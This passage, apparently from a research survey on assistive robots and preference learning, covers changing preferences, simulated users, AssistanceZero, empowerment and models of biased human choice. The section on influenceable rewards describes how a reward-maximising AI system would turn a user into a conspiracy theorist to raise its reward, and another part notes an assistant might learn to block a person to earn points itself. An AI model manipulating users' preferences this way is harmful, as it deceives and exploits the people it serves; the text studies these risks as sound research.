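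Some apparent drift in preferences is a response to circumstances. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger makes people more impatient. A diner who wants fast bites at the start of every meal and slow ones at the end has a stable preference that depends on hunger. The robot should include the stage of the meal in its state instead of forgetting and relearning the same pattern every day.

### When the robot changes what someone wants

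In the filter above, the chance that preferences change doesn't depend on the robot's actions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where it does in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is an MDP with a set Θ of possible preference parameters and a separate reward function for each θ in Θ. An action can change both the state and θ, with probabilities that depend on the current state, θ and the action.

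Carroll and colleagues' θ includes any beliefs and moods that affect how the person judges an action. Each θ scores every action, including actions taken while the person had a different θ. An ordinary MDP has one reward function to maximise, but a DR-MDP doesn't specify which of its reward functions should count.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions differently in each state:

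| Bob's present state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system tries to maximise the reward he feels at each moment. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H points. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more (20 points versus 0). Influencing him earns more over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). The system therefore changes Bob if it plans over three or more steps, even though he objected at the start.

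Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can be permanently switched from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, a system that maximises reward as felt at the time and plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if he starts in his natural state, since he then scores every conspiracy theory at −100. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he stopped believing by chance, the system would try to change him back. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because Bob would keep asking for conspiracy theories.

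A robot that helps with eating could face a similar choice. A man recovering from a stroke may want to lift his own fork, although it is slow and frustrating. If the robot maximises his satisfaction at each moment, it might do best by feeding him until he no longer wants to try. If it instead relied on preferences it learned in the first week, when he was exhausted and wanted to be fed, it might keep feeding him when he would rather practise.

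### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences count. Some of them refer to what would have happened if the system had done nothing:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the person's preferences at that step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
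| Final reward | Every step, judged by their preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections; influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Every step, judged by their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or make the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, judged by the preferences they would have had by then without the system | Gives up on helping them improve those preferences, and can still influence them |
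| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out helpful influence, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, judged by present preferences | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still move the person away from it |
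| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another | Often permits only inaction |

Shortening the planning horizon isn't a complete solution. A system with a myopic objective, which looks only one step ahead, won't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the first step lowers its reward. But it may show someone clickbait, which brings a reward now and damages their trust later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that damage, but also gives it time to influence people in slower ways.

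Inaction is also hard to define for a care robot. A recommendation system can show nothing, but a person who depends on a robot for meals can't eat if it does nothing. A designer might compare the robot with a human caregiver instead, although caregivers influence people too. Carroll and colleagues accept that a suitable baseline can be hard to find and say this calls for more caution about influence.

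Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state in an ordinary MDP either amounts to choosing real-time reward or leaves the choice of objective open. Real-time reward could be defended on the grounds that the gains outweigh the loss if Bob's scores are right, but this assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Comparing their scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. If the natural Bob strengthened his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, the influenced Bob could raise his own score in response.

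Carroll and colleagues make the choice harder still with a second example that has exactly the same numbers. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but it gives her energy, and she is then glad of it. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob. An objective that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

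### Which self should count?

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this question with the case of a man who had wanted to be a poet when he was young but no longer did. Pettigrew (2023) reports in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* that Parfit thought it would be strange for the man to devote his life to poetry because of a desire he had lost. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case to show another flaw in judging by initial preferences. Their poet wants to write even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows this wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to hate it.

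As a compromise, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their values. If a designer did this with Bob's two sets of scores, always doing nothing would beat always influencing him only if the natural Bob got more than about 65 per cent of the weight. The weights can reflect facts that the scores leave out, so Bob and Diana need not get the same answer. But the designer has to justify the weights, put both selves' scores on a common scale, and decide whether to count a self that will exist only if the system creates it.

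Pettigrew discusses dementia in terms that apply to choices a feeding robot might face. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian writes a living will asking for vegetarian meals, and later, with advanced dementia, asks for meat. Pettigrew argues that past selves can have a claim on later ones, for example if they made sacrifices to build the person's savings, but he finds such a claim less plausible here. Dementia can make someone's beliefs about consequences unreliable without making their desires less legitimate. He therefore favours helping people with dementia get what they now want, and being very slow to impose other values. Many people think instead that carers should respect living wills regardless. A robot that always followed recent choices would act in line with Pettigrew's view, even if nobody had decided that it should.

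Pettigrew also defends some preferences that people form because their options are limited. Someone with few activities available may pay closer attention to each one and find real value in it. He contrasts this with preferences formed under oppression, which may deserve more suspicion. If a robot can serve only soft food and its user comes to like soft food, the robot can't tell from that change alone whether the user has found something to enjoy or given up on something better.

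In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They say people construct preferences from deeper values, and these preferences can change or conflict. When someone is still learning what they like, an AI system can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This doesn't work when their values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should agree on standards for a good assistant, and that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet those standards instead. It would still learn each user's preferences, but it would also respect the user's autonomy and let their values develop without manipulation.

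Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing how fast a robot moves a fork is probably such a task. Deciding whether to take over from someone who is struggling to feed themselves is harder, and a standard could settle it in advance, for example by requiring the robot to wait until the person asks for help.

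An obvious objection is that this doesn't solve the problem, because a good assistant allows acceptable changes in a person's values and avoids manipulation, and someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can train systems on people's judgements about what good assistance looks like. People may disagree in these judgements, but they can consider the purpose of the influence, and so can judge Bob's and Diana's cases differently.

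## Experiments with simulated users

To measure how well a robot has inferred someone's preferences, researchers need to know what that person wants. If they ask a real person, they have to assume that the person reports those preferences accurately. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives this as a reason for using simulated users. The researchers write a reward function into a program, let the program act, and compare the robot's inference with the reward function they wrote. They can also study one bias at a time, whereas real people have a mixture of them. The results apply to real people only to the extent that the program behaves like them.

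### Helping to build an unknown house

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The site has 1,100 positions, and each can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain a point for each action that brings the building one step closer to the plan and lose a point for each action that takes it a step further away.

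The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high rewards. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, it placed and broke blocks roughly at random, and most of these actions were wrong, so the clearest lesson was that touching blocks loses points. Learning which blocks are worth placing, given what the person has done, is much harder because the shared reward also depends on the person's own actions and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong.

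A simulated person working alone placed or broke 200 blocks on average and completed 71 per cent of the house. With the PPO assistant, the person needed 203 actions and the assistant contributed nothing. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing correct blocks, which raised its share of the house to 7 per cent. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can earn the points itself.

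Laidlaw and colleagues did better with an algorithm that separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search has to know what each move leads to and how many points it earns. In the building game both depend on the hidden plan, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict what was missing. From the history of the game, the network estimates:

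- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- the total reward still to come;
- which actions the assistant should consider first.

The network can learn the first two because the simulation contains the true plan and records the person's actions. The assistant uses the network's predictions about blocks as its belief about θ. If the network predicts a 60 per cent chance of stone at an empty position, placing stone there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40 per cent, placing stone would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

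With this assistant, the simulated person took 158 actions instead of 200. The pair completed 80 per cent of the house, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. These results were no worse when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the assistant's advantage over PPO did not come from extra computing during the game.

The researchers also had to decide how the simulated person should behave. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people, who worked alone in half of them and with an experienced player in the rest. They then compared eight models of a person with these recordings. Four of them show the pattern:

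| Model of the person | Error in predicting real players' actions (lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The noisy-rational model built far faster than people do and was the worst at predicting their actions. Pure imitation predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers chose the combined model, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitation model predicts a person would do. An assistant trained with this simulated person reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant much as companies begin training chatbots, first to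 predict a builder's actions and then to copy the experienced player, but it saved only four actions.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with the new assistant, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one example on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. When the person breaks one extra block, the assistant helps break the rest.

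This is strong evidence that a robot can use an assistance game with a vast number of goals, and that training with a good simulated person can carry over to real people. But the participants had a plan in front of them, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. Only the finished house counted, whereas many of a care recipient's preferences concern how the robot does its work. The researchers also fixed the simulated person's policy before training the assistant, as Fern and colleagues did, so the method does not model how a person might learn to teach the assistant.

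### When the simulated person is biased

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested what happens when people make systematic mistakes. They started with a perfectly rational planner and changed one part of its calculation at a time. For example, they simulated an optimist by inflating the chances of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person by ignoring distant rewards. The robot then inferred the reward function using either the correct model of the person or the noisy-rational model.

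When the robot had the correct model of a simulated user's behavior, it could often infer preferences more easily from a biased user than from a perfectly rational one. In small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, every departure from rationality tested, except loss aversion, improved the robot's inference at some strength.

In one driving simulation, a robot learns more about a driver's preferences when the driver plans less far ahead. The driver has to join a line of cars and has one of four reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so the robot learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges, except when they care a great deal about speed and leave the road to overtake. This difference gives the robot about one bit of information, half of what it needs to tell the four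 reward functions apart.

Random mistakes can help in the same way. Suppose one diner values a slow approach one point more than a fast one, and another values it three points more. If both always choose the better option, they behave identically. With β = 1, the first chooses the slow approach 73 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent, so a robot can infer the strength of each diner's preference from how often they make mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan proved that in some tasks a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about their reward function, while a noisy-rational person's policy reveals it completely.

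The robot gets these benefits only if it knows how the person is biased. When it wrongly assumed the noisy-rational model, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. In one maze, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot assumes that they considered both and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much. Hong and colleagues' theorem guarantees small errors only when the robot's model is nearly right, so it does not rule out such mistakes.

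A rough model of the person's bias often worked better than the noisy-rational model. This was true when the robot correctly assumed that the person was short-sighted but misestimated the degree, and when it confused a short planning horizon with a steep discount on later rewards.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which keeps the noisy-rational model and adjusts only β. Their simulated people first acted on reward functions that the robot knew, so the robot could find the β that best explained their choices. It then used this β to infer an unknown reward function. The fitted β gave better results than a default of 1 for people who were short-sighted and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it did not help with optimists.

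The results differ because β carries over between tasks better for short-sighted users than for optimists. Short-sighted users seemed about equally unreliable whatever they wanted, so the β from the practice tasks still applied. Optimists seemed more reliable under some reward functions than others. When their optimism was extreme, no reward function made the noisy-rational model fit their behaviour well. With extremely short-sighted users, the model fitted closely, but about equally well under many reward functions, so the robot still could not tell which was right.

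Ghosal and colleagues also found that β affects which kind of evidence a robot should ask for. Demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, but choices between two options were better when people made many mistakes. A demonstration gives an unreliable person many opportunities to do something uninformative, whereas the robot can pick the two options so that either answer is useful. This suggests a feeding robot should ask someone with a severe tremor to compare two approaches rather than steer the arm.

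The researchers checked these findings with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was especially useful when the robot chose which kind of evidence to request. However, the participants were following reward functions they had been given. A care recipient may not be able to act convincingly on an artificial preference, and may choose more carefully when the choice affects their own meal.

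### Helping without inferring preferences

Because inference can go so wrong, some researchers have tried to do without it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues train an assistant to increase the effect that a person's actions have on the future. They measure this effect, called empowerment, as

average of log [P(later state | present state, person's action) / P(later state | present state)]

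Suppose someone presses each of two buttons equally often. If their cup stays out of reach whichever button they press, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and they have no influence. Without needing to know whether they are thirsty, the robot can make one button bring the cup and the other leave it in place, which raises the ratio to two and gives the person one bit of influence.

These probabilities are hard to calculate in a complicated environment, so Myers and colleagues train a network to distinguish states that really followed from states chosen at random. They do this once with the person's action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula, and the assistant uses this estimate as its reward.

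They proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a noisy-rational person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person could want any state as much as any other. Real diners are more predictable, since almost all of them would rather eat soup than have it spilled on the floor.

They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the person. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

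| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but the reward-inference method was a weak baseline. It hardly beat random actions in the first kitchen and did much worse than random in the last. The results do not show how empowerment would compare with a stronger method, such as the one in *AssistanceZero*.

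A more basic problem is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child, which will limit where they can go on holiday. A robot that maximised empowerment might avoid helping someone into bed, where they can do less. It would also have little reason to choose a gentle approach over a fast one if both left the person equally able to act afterwards. For care, empowerment may be more useful as a check on a robot that infers preferences, for example to stop it from moving a phone out of reach.

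### Care and household tasks

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) involves physical contact, unlike Minecraft and Overcooked. It simulates a robot arm that scratches a humanoid partner's itch, brushes its teeth, feeds it, washes it or lifts its arm. The partner can help by moving its head or one arm. Partners differ in how much force and speed they like and how much they mind repeated contact, and some have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement.

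The researchers trained 630 simulated partners for each task. In a deliberately hard test, they trained the robot with the five partners with the strongest preference for speed, then paired it with the other 625. Its performance dropped significantly, almost entirely because it failed to satisfy the new partners' preferences. The drop was much smaller when the robot trained with more partners or with a representative sample. Although the robot received each partner's preferences as input and did not have to infer them, it could not act well on combinations that were absent from its training.

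Robots that take instructions in ordinary language have a similar weakness. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its 312 simulated tasks include preferences about movement (keep away from the stove), technique (pick up the mug by its handle) and choice of object (use a coaster, because this user likes to protect tables). The best model completed 97.6 per cent of tasks without a preference to follow. When the instructions included a preference about technique, it completed every task but scored only 25 per cent for satisfying the preference. Each run could score 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent, so a typical run earned the lowest score above zero.

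Li and colleagues report an overall preference score of 38 per cent for this model, but its scores for the three kinds of preference are only 19 to 25 per cent. An average cannot be higher than all of its parts, so the lower figures are probably a better guide. Further training on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences raised the overall score to 82 per cent in familiar scenes, but it fell to 28 per cent when the researchers rearranged the objects. The model had apparently learned how to satisfy each preference in particular scenes without learning a rule it could apply elsewhere.

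In another test, the preference conflicted with the task. The robot completed the task in 33 per cent of runs, followed the preference in 29 per cent, and did neither in the rest. The benchmark does not test whether a robot would notice the conflict and ask what to do.

A robot that tidies or fetches without being asked has to infer both what someone wants and when they want it. Researchers have usually tested such robots by replaying recordings of people's days and checking whether the robot predicts the next action. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, show that this test can be misleading. They used two existing methods that scored above 0.6 on recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed actions. They then had robots using each method act in a simulated home, where a language model decided whether the user would accept the robot's action,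 undo it, or move the object somewhere else. The scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. With the second method, the user had to take 16 extra actions for every 10 they would have taken without the robot.

Once a robot puts a bowl in the wrong place, the home no longer resembles the ones it learned from, so the robot makes more mistakes. A recording cannot show this, because the person recorded never has to deal with the robot's mistakes. Retraining did not solve the problem, because the new data included the results of the robot's errors.

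Patel and Chernova designed a robot that copes better. It groups a user's past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast, and learns the usual steps for each. During the day it keeps many hypotheses about the user's current goals and predicts which goals will come next. If the user undoes something, the robot avoids repeating it for a while. This robot saved 18 per cent of the user's actions but made 12 per cent harder because an object was not where the user expected. A robot with perfect predictions would have saved 44 per cent.

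Most of these simulated users have fixed preferences. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated sudden changes in preference using ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. For some users, they reversed the ratings, so that the best answer became the worst. A system that had stopped learning then scored 0.48, worse than the 0.54 for choosing answers at random, because it kept choosing answers that these users now disliked.

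The filter in the previous section handled change by gradually forgetting all its evidence at the same rate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy instead make the system less certain only about the features that led to a surprisingly bad prediction. If someone starts to prefer longer answers, the system can relearn their preferred length without forgetting that they also want accurate answers. This selective forgetting scored 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 than methods that forget everything equally. A feeding robot could use the same idea when a diner changes their mind about speed but not about distance. But like Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' method, selective forgetting needs a rating every time.

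### The limits of a simulated user

The choice of simulated user can change a result considerably. Patel and Chernova also tested their robot with a simpler user, who followed a fixed routine, skipped any step the robot had already done, and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. The robot saved this user 31 per cent of their actions, compared with 18 per cent for the first user. The simulation doesn't show which figure is closer to what a real household would experience. Neither user took up new goals in the time saved or could get annoyed and switch the robot off.

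Simulated users also have only the preferences that researchers thought to include. The partners in *Assistax* have preferences about force, speed and repeated contact, so experiments with them could not reveal that someone hates having a robot arm between them and the friend they are eating with. Li and colleagues asked 15 people how plausible the simulated preferences were, and the average rating was 8.4 out of 10. The preferences are therefore unlikely to be absurd, but the rating does not show how many people hold them, how strongly, or what else those people care about.

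If the simulated person and the robot's model of that person use the same formula, a successful test shows only that the robot's calculations work. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing their models with recordings of real players. But they recorded only five people, and modeling someone who controls a robot with small head movements would require data from people who do the same.

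## Experiments on how people really choose

The noisy-rational model allows for many mistakes, but it makes the easily tested prediction that someone with two options will choose the worse one no more than half the time, because even at β = 0 they choose at random. In some situations, however, most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, or keep making the same mistake. Researchers have adapted the model to several of these departures, usually by changing one part of the formula at a time.

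### Risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) designed a game in which a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. The noisy-rational model therefore predicts that people will choose the unstable tower at least half the time. Ten people who played with the robot built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, and most of the 50 people in an online version also chose it.

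To explain this, Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. It distorts both the rewards and the probabilities:

perceived reward = R^a for a gain, or −λ × (−R)^b for a loss

perceived probability = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The exponents a, b and c are at most one. If a is below one, each extra point matters less than the one before. If λ is above one, losses matter more than gains of the same size. If c is below one, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With c at 0.7, for example, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 11 per cent. The model multiplies each perceived reward by its perceived probability, adds up the results, and uses the total instead of the expected reward in the noisy-rational formula.

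Suppose a player judges probabilities correctly but has a = 0.5. The stable tower is then worth √20 ≈ 4.5 to them, and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 ≈ 2.0. If β = 0.5, they choose the stable tower 77 per cent of the time.

In a survey about driving, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a charge for returning the car late. Most people stopped when the light had a 95 per cent chance of turning red, which was the better choice, but most also stopped when the chance was only 5 per cent and driving on was better. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so the bias toward stopping matters mainly when the options are close in value.

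These comparisons gave prospect theory an advantage, because the researchers scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to, and prospect theory has more parameters to adjust. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted both models to each of 17 people's choices in one maze and tested the models' predictions in another. Prospect theory still predicted better. Twelve of the 17 people gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen settled for about 0.9 points when they could have had 1.6 with a 5 per cent risk of losing 10. Overweighting small probabilities explains both choices. With c at 0.7, the chance of 25 points feels worth 2.7, and the risk of losing 10 feels like a loss of 1.1 instead of 0.5.

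In the cup game, a robot that used the noisy-rational model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted. When the robot used prospect theory instead, people finished sooner and its arm moved a shorter distance. But the robot was given the points and the odds in advance, and a robot in someone's kitchen would have to learn them.

The robot also just had to keep out of the way, so it didn't matter whether choosing the stable tower was a mistake. A feeding robot may have to decide whether a person's choice is a mistake. Someone who always chooses the slow approach may overestimate the chance that a fast one will poke them, or they may judge the chance correctly and hate being poked. The robot could reassure them in the first case, but should go slowly in the second.

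### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Suppose a woman uses a joystick to steer a robot arm holding a fork. She believes the arm stops when she lets go, but it coasts for another five centimetres. She wants the fork to stop ten centimetres from her mouth, and it keeps stopping at five. If the robot assumes she understands the controls, it will infer that she wants the fork five centimetres away.

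Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the noisy-rational model but work out the value of each action from what the person expects it to do:

value of action = average of (reward + γ × value of next state), over the next states the *person* expects

The learner observes a person attempting tasks with known goals and searches for the beliefs about the controls that make the person's actions most probable. It needs data from several goals, because with only one, the belief that every button led to the goal could explain anything the person did.

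Twelve people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing game described earlier, with nine possible landing sites. Their actions best fit a model in which the game ran more slowly than it really did, as if they expected weaker forces and gentler movement. An assistance program used this model to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then carried out the action that would bring it closest to that outcome. This didn't require knowing where the player wanted to land. Each person played 45 games with this help and 45 without. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.8 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale.

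The players may have understood the physics correctly. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may understand how a system works but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too complicated. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. The assistance helped regardless of the cause, but a robot meant to teach the player would need to identify it.

The researchers used simulated users, not real people, to test whether the method helps a robot infer preferences. These simulated users had mixed up their buttons. Standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from them, but learned accurate ones when given the fitted beliefs.

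People can also misjudge the current state of the system. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, tried to correct this by changing what they see. In another Lunar Lander experiment with 12 people, a program learned how each player responded to the craft's tilt indicator and exaggerated the displayed tilt to suit that player. Players kept the craft more level while still controlling it themselves.

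### Doing the best one can

Someone who knows exactly how a robot works may still be unable to make it do what they want. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) imagine a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee, and the robot has to decide whether they meant to spill it.

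The noisy-rational model gives the probability of a whole demonstration as

P(demonstration | θ) = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the comparison set

The comparison set contains every demonstration the robot assumes the person could have given. Standard IRL includes every movement the arm can make, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey include only the movements this person could probably have demonstrated.

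For example, suppose β is 1 and the robot starts out treating two explanations as equally likely. Either the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup and loses a point for each quarter spilled, or they want to spill it and gain a point for each quarter. The robot first compares the demonstration with five outcomes, from spilling nothing to spilling everything. Three of these are better than the demonstration for someone who wants to keep the coffee, but only one is better for someone who wants to spill it, so the robot concludes that the person probably meant to spill it.

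Now remove the three outcomes that this person can't achieve. The only alternative left is to spill the whole cup. Compared with that, the demonstration is the better choice for someone who wants to keep the coffee and the worse choice for someone who wants to spill it, so the robot reaches the opposite conclusion. The demonstration and its reward are the same as before, and only the sum they are divided by has changed:

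| Comparison set | Chance of this demonstration if they want to keep the coffee | Chance if they want to spill it | Belief in "keep" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five outcomes | 3% | 23% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Three quarters or all spilled | 73% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Only the demonstration | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows a robot that underestimates the person's options so badly that it thinks they had no choice. The robot learns nothing, but it isn't misled. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, if the person always makes their best available choice, this is the worst outcome of underestimating, while overestimating can make the robot certain of the wrong reward function.

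People try to give good demonstrations, so the robot can't rely on them to show it what else they could have done. Suppose someone with a β of 5 could either tilt the cup or turn it over, and turning it over was worth one point less. The chance of seeing them turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations would be at most 29 per cent. The researchers instead generate alternatives from each demonstration by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command for longer. They assume that anyone who gave the demonstration could also have given these easier versions.

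Ten students tested the method by steering a seven-joint robot arm with a joystick that moved in only two directions. They tried to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker, and carry coffee. The researchers made each task harder, for example by linking the arm's movement to the tilt of the cup. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL with the full comparison set. The robot's movements also came closer to what the students had wanted. The new method also did better than a version that generated alternatives only by adding small errors.

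This result is promising for people with tremors or weak hands, but the researchers imposed the same difficulties on every student, whereas a disabled user's abilities may change from day to day. The method can also infer the wrong preference when people have more control than it assumes. If a diner deliberately chooses a medium speed and the robot compares it only with faster speeds, it may infer that the diner would have preferred the slowest speed.

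### Giving in to temptation, or planning around it

The hyperbolic discounting described earlier can make people abandon their plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that distinguishes people who foresee this from people who don't. In the model, a reward d steps away is worth reward / (1 + k × d), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. A naive planner assumes that the values they now place on rewards will stay the same, while a sophisticated planner knows that each reward will look larger as they approach it. Both choose actions by the noisy-rational rule.

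In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. The shop has two identical branches, and the short route to the café passes the further one. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 points and the café is worth 25 (these numbers are invented):

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the further doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
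| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 2.5 | – |
| Further doughnut shop | 4 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Café by the long route | 8 | 2.8 | – |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the short route because it has the highest value at the start, but when she reaches the doughnut shop, she goes in. Beth is sophisticated. She knows that she would stop for doughnuts on the short route, which makes it worth only 2.0 to her, so she takes the long route.

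A noisy-rational model can only attribute Alice's and Beth's choices to chance. If Alice had wanted doughnuts all along, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if Beth wanted the café, she should have taken the short route. A robot using this model could therefore give the wrong help. For example, a robotic wheelchair that treated Beth's detour as a mistake might steer her back past the doughnuts.

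Accounting for temptation also changes what the robot infers. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by one person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to a café. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, but their model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café.

The human data in this study come from observers. When 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route and knew that she usually went to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When 71 others saw a route without this background, they more often suggested that the walker had different tastes or didn't know which places were open. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, only 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other,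 but not that it recovers the preferences of someone who is really tempted.

### How far ahead people look

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model of people who look further ahead in some situations than in others. It combines several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps:

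P(action | state) = sum over depths h of P(h | state) × P(action | state, planner with depth h)

Each planner uses a learned estimate for everything beyond its last step. The researchers first trained the planners, then fit the probability of each planning depth to people's recorded actions.

They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched what people did in episodes it had not seen:

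| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
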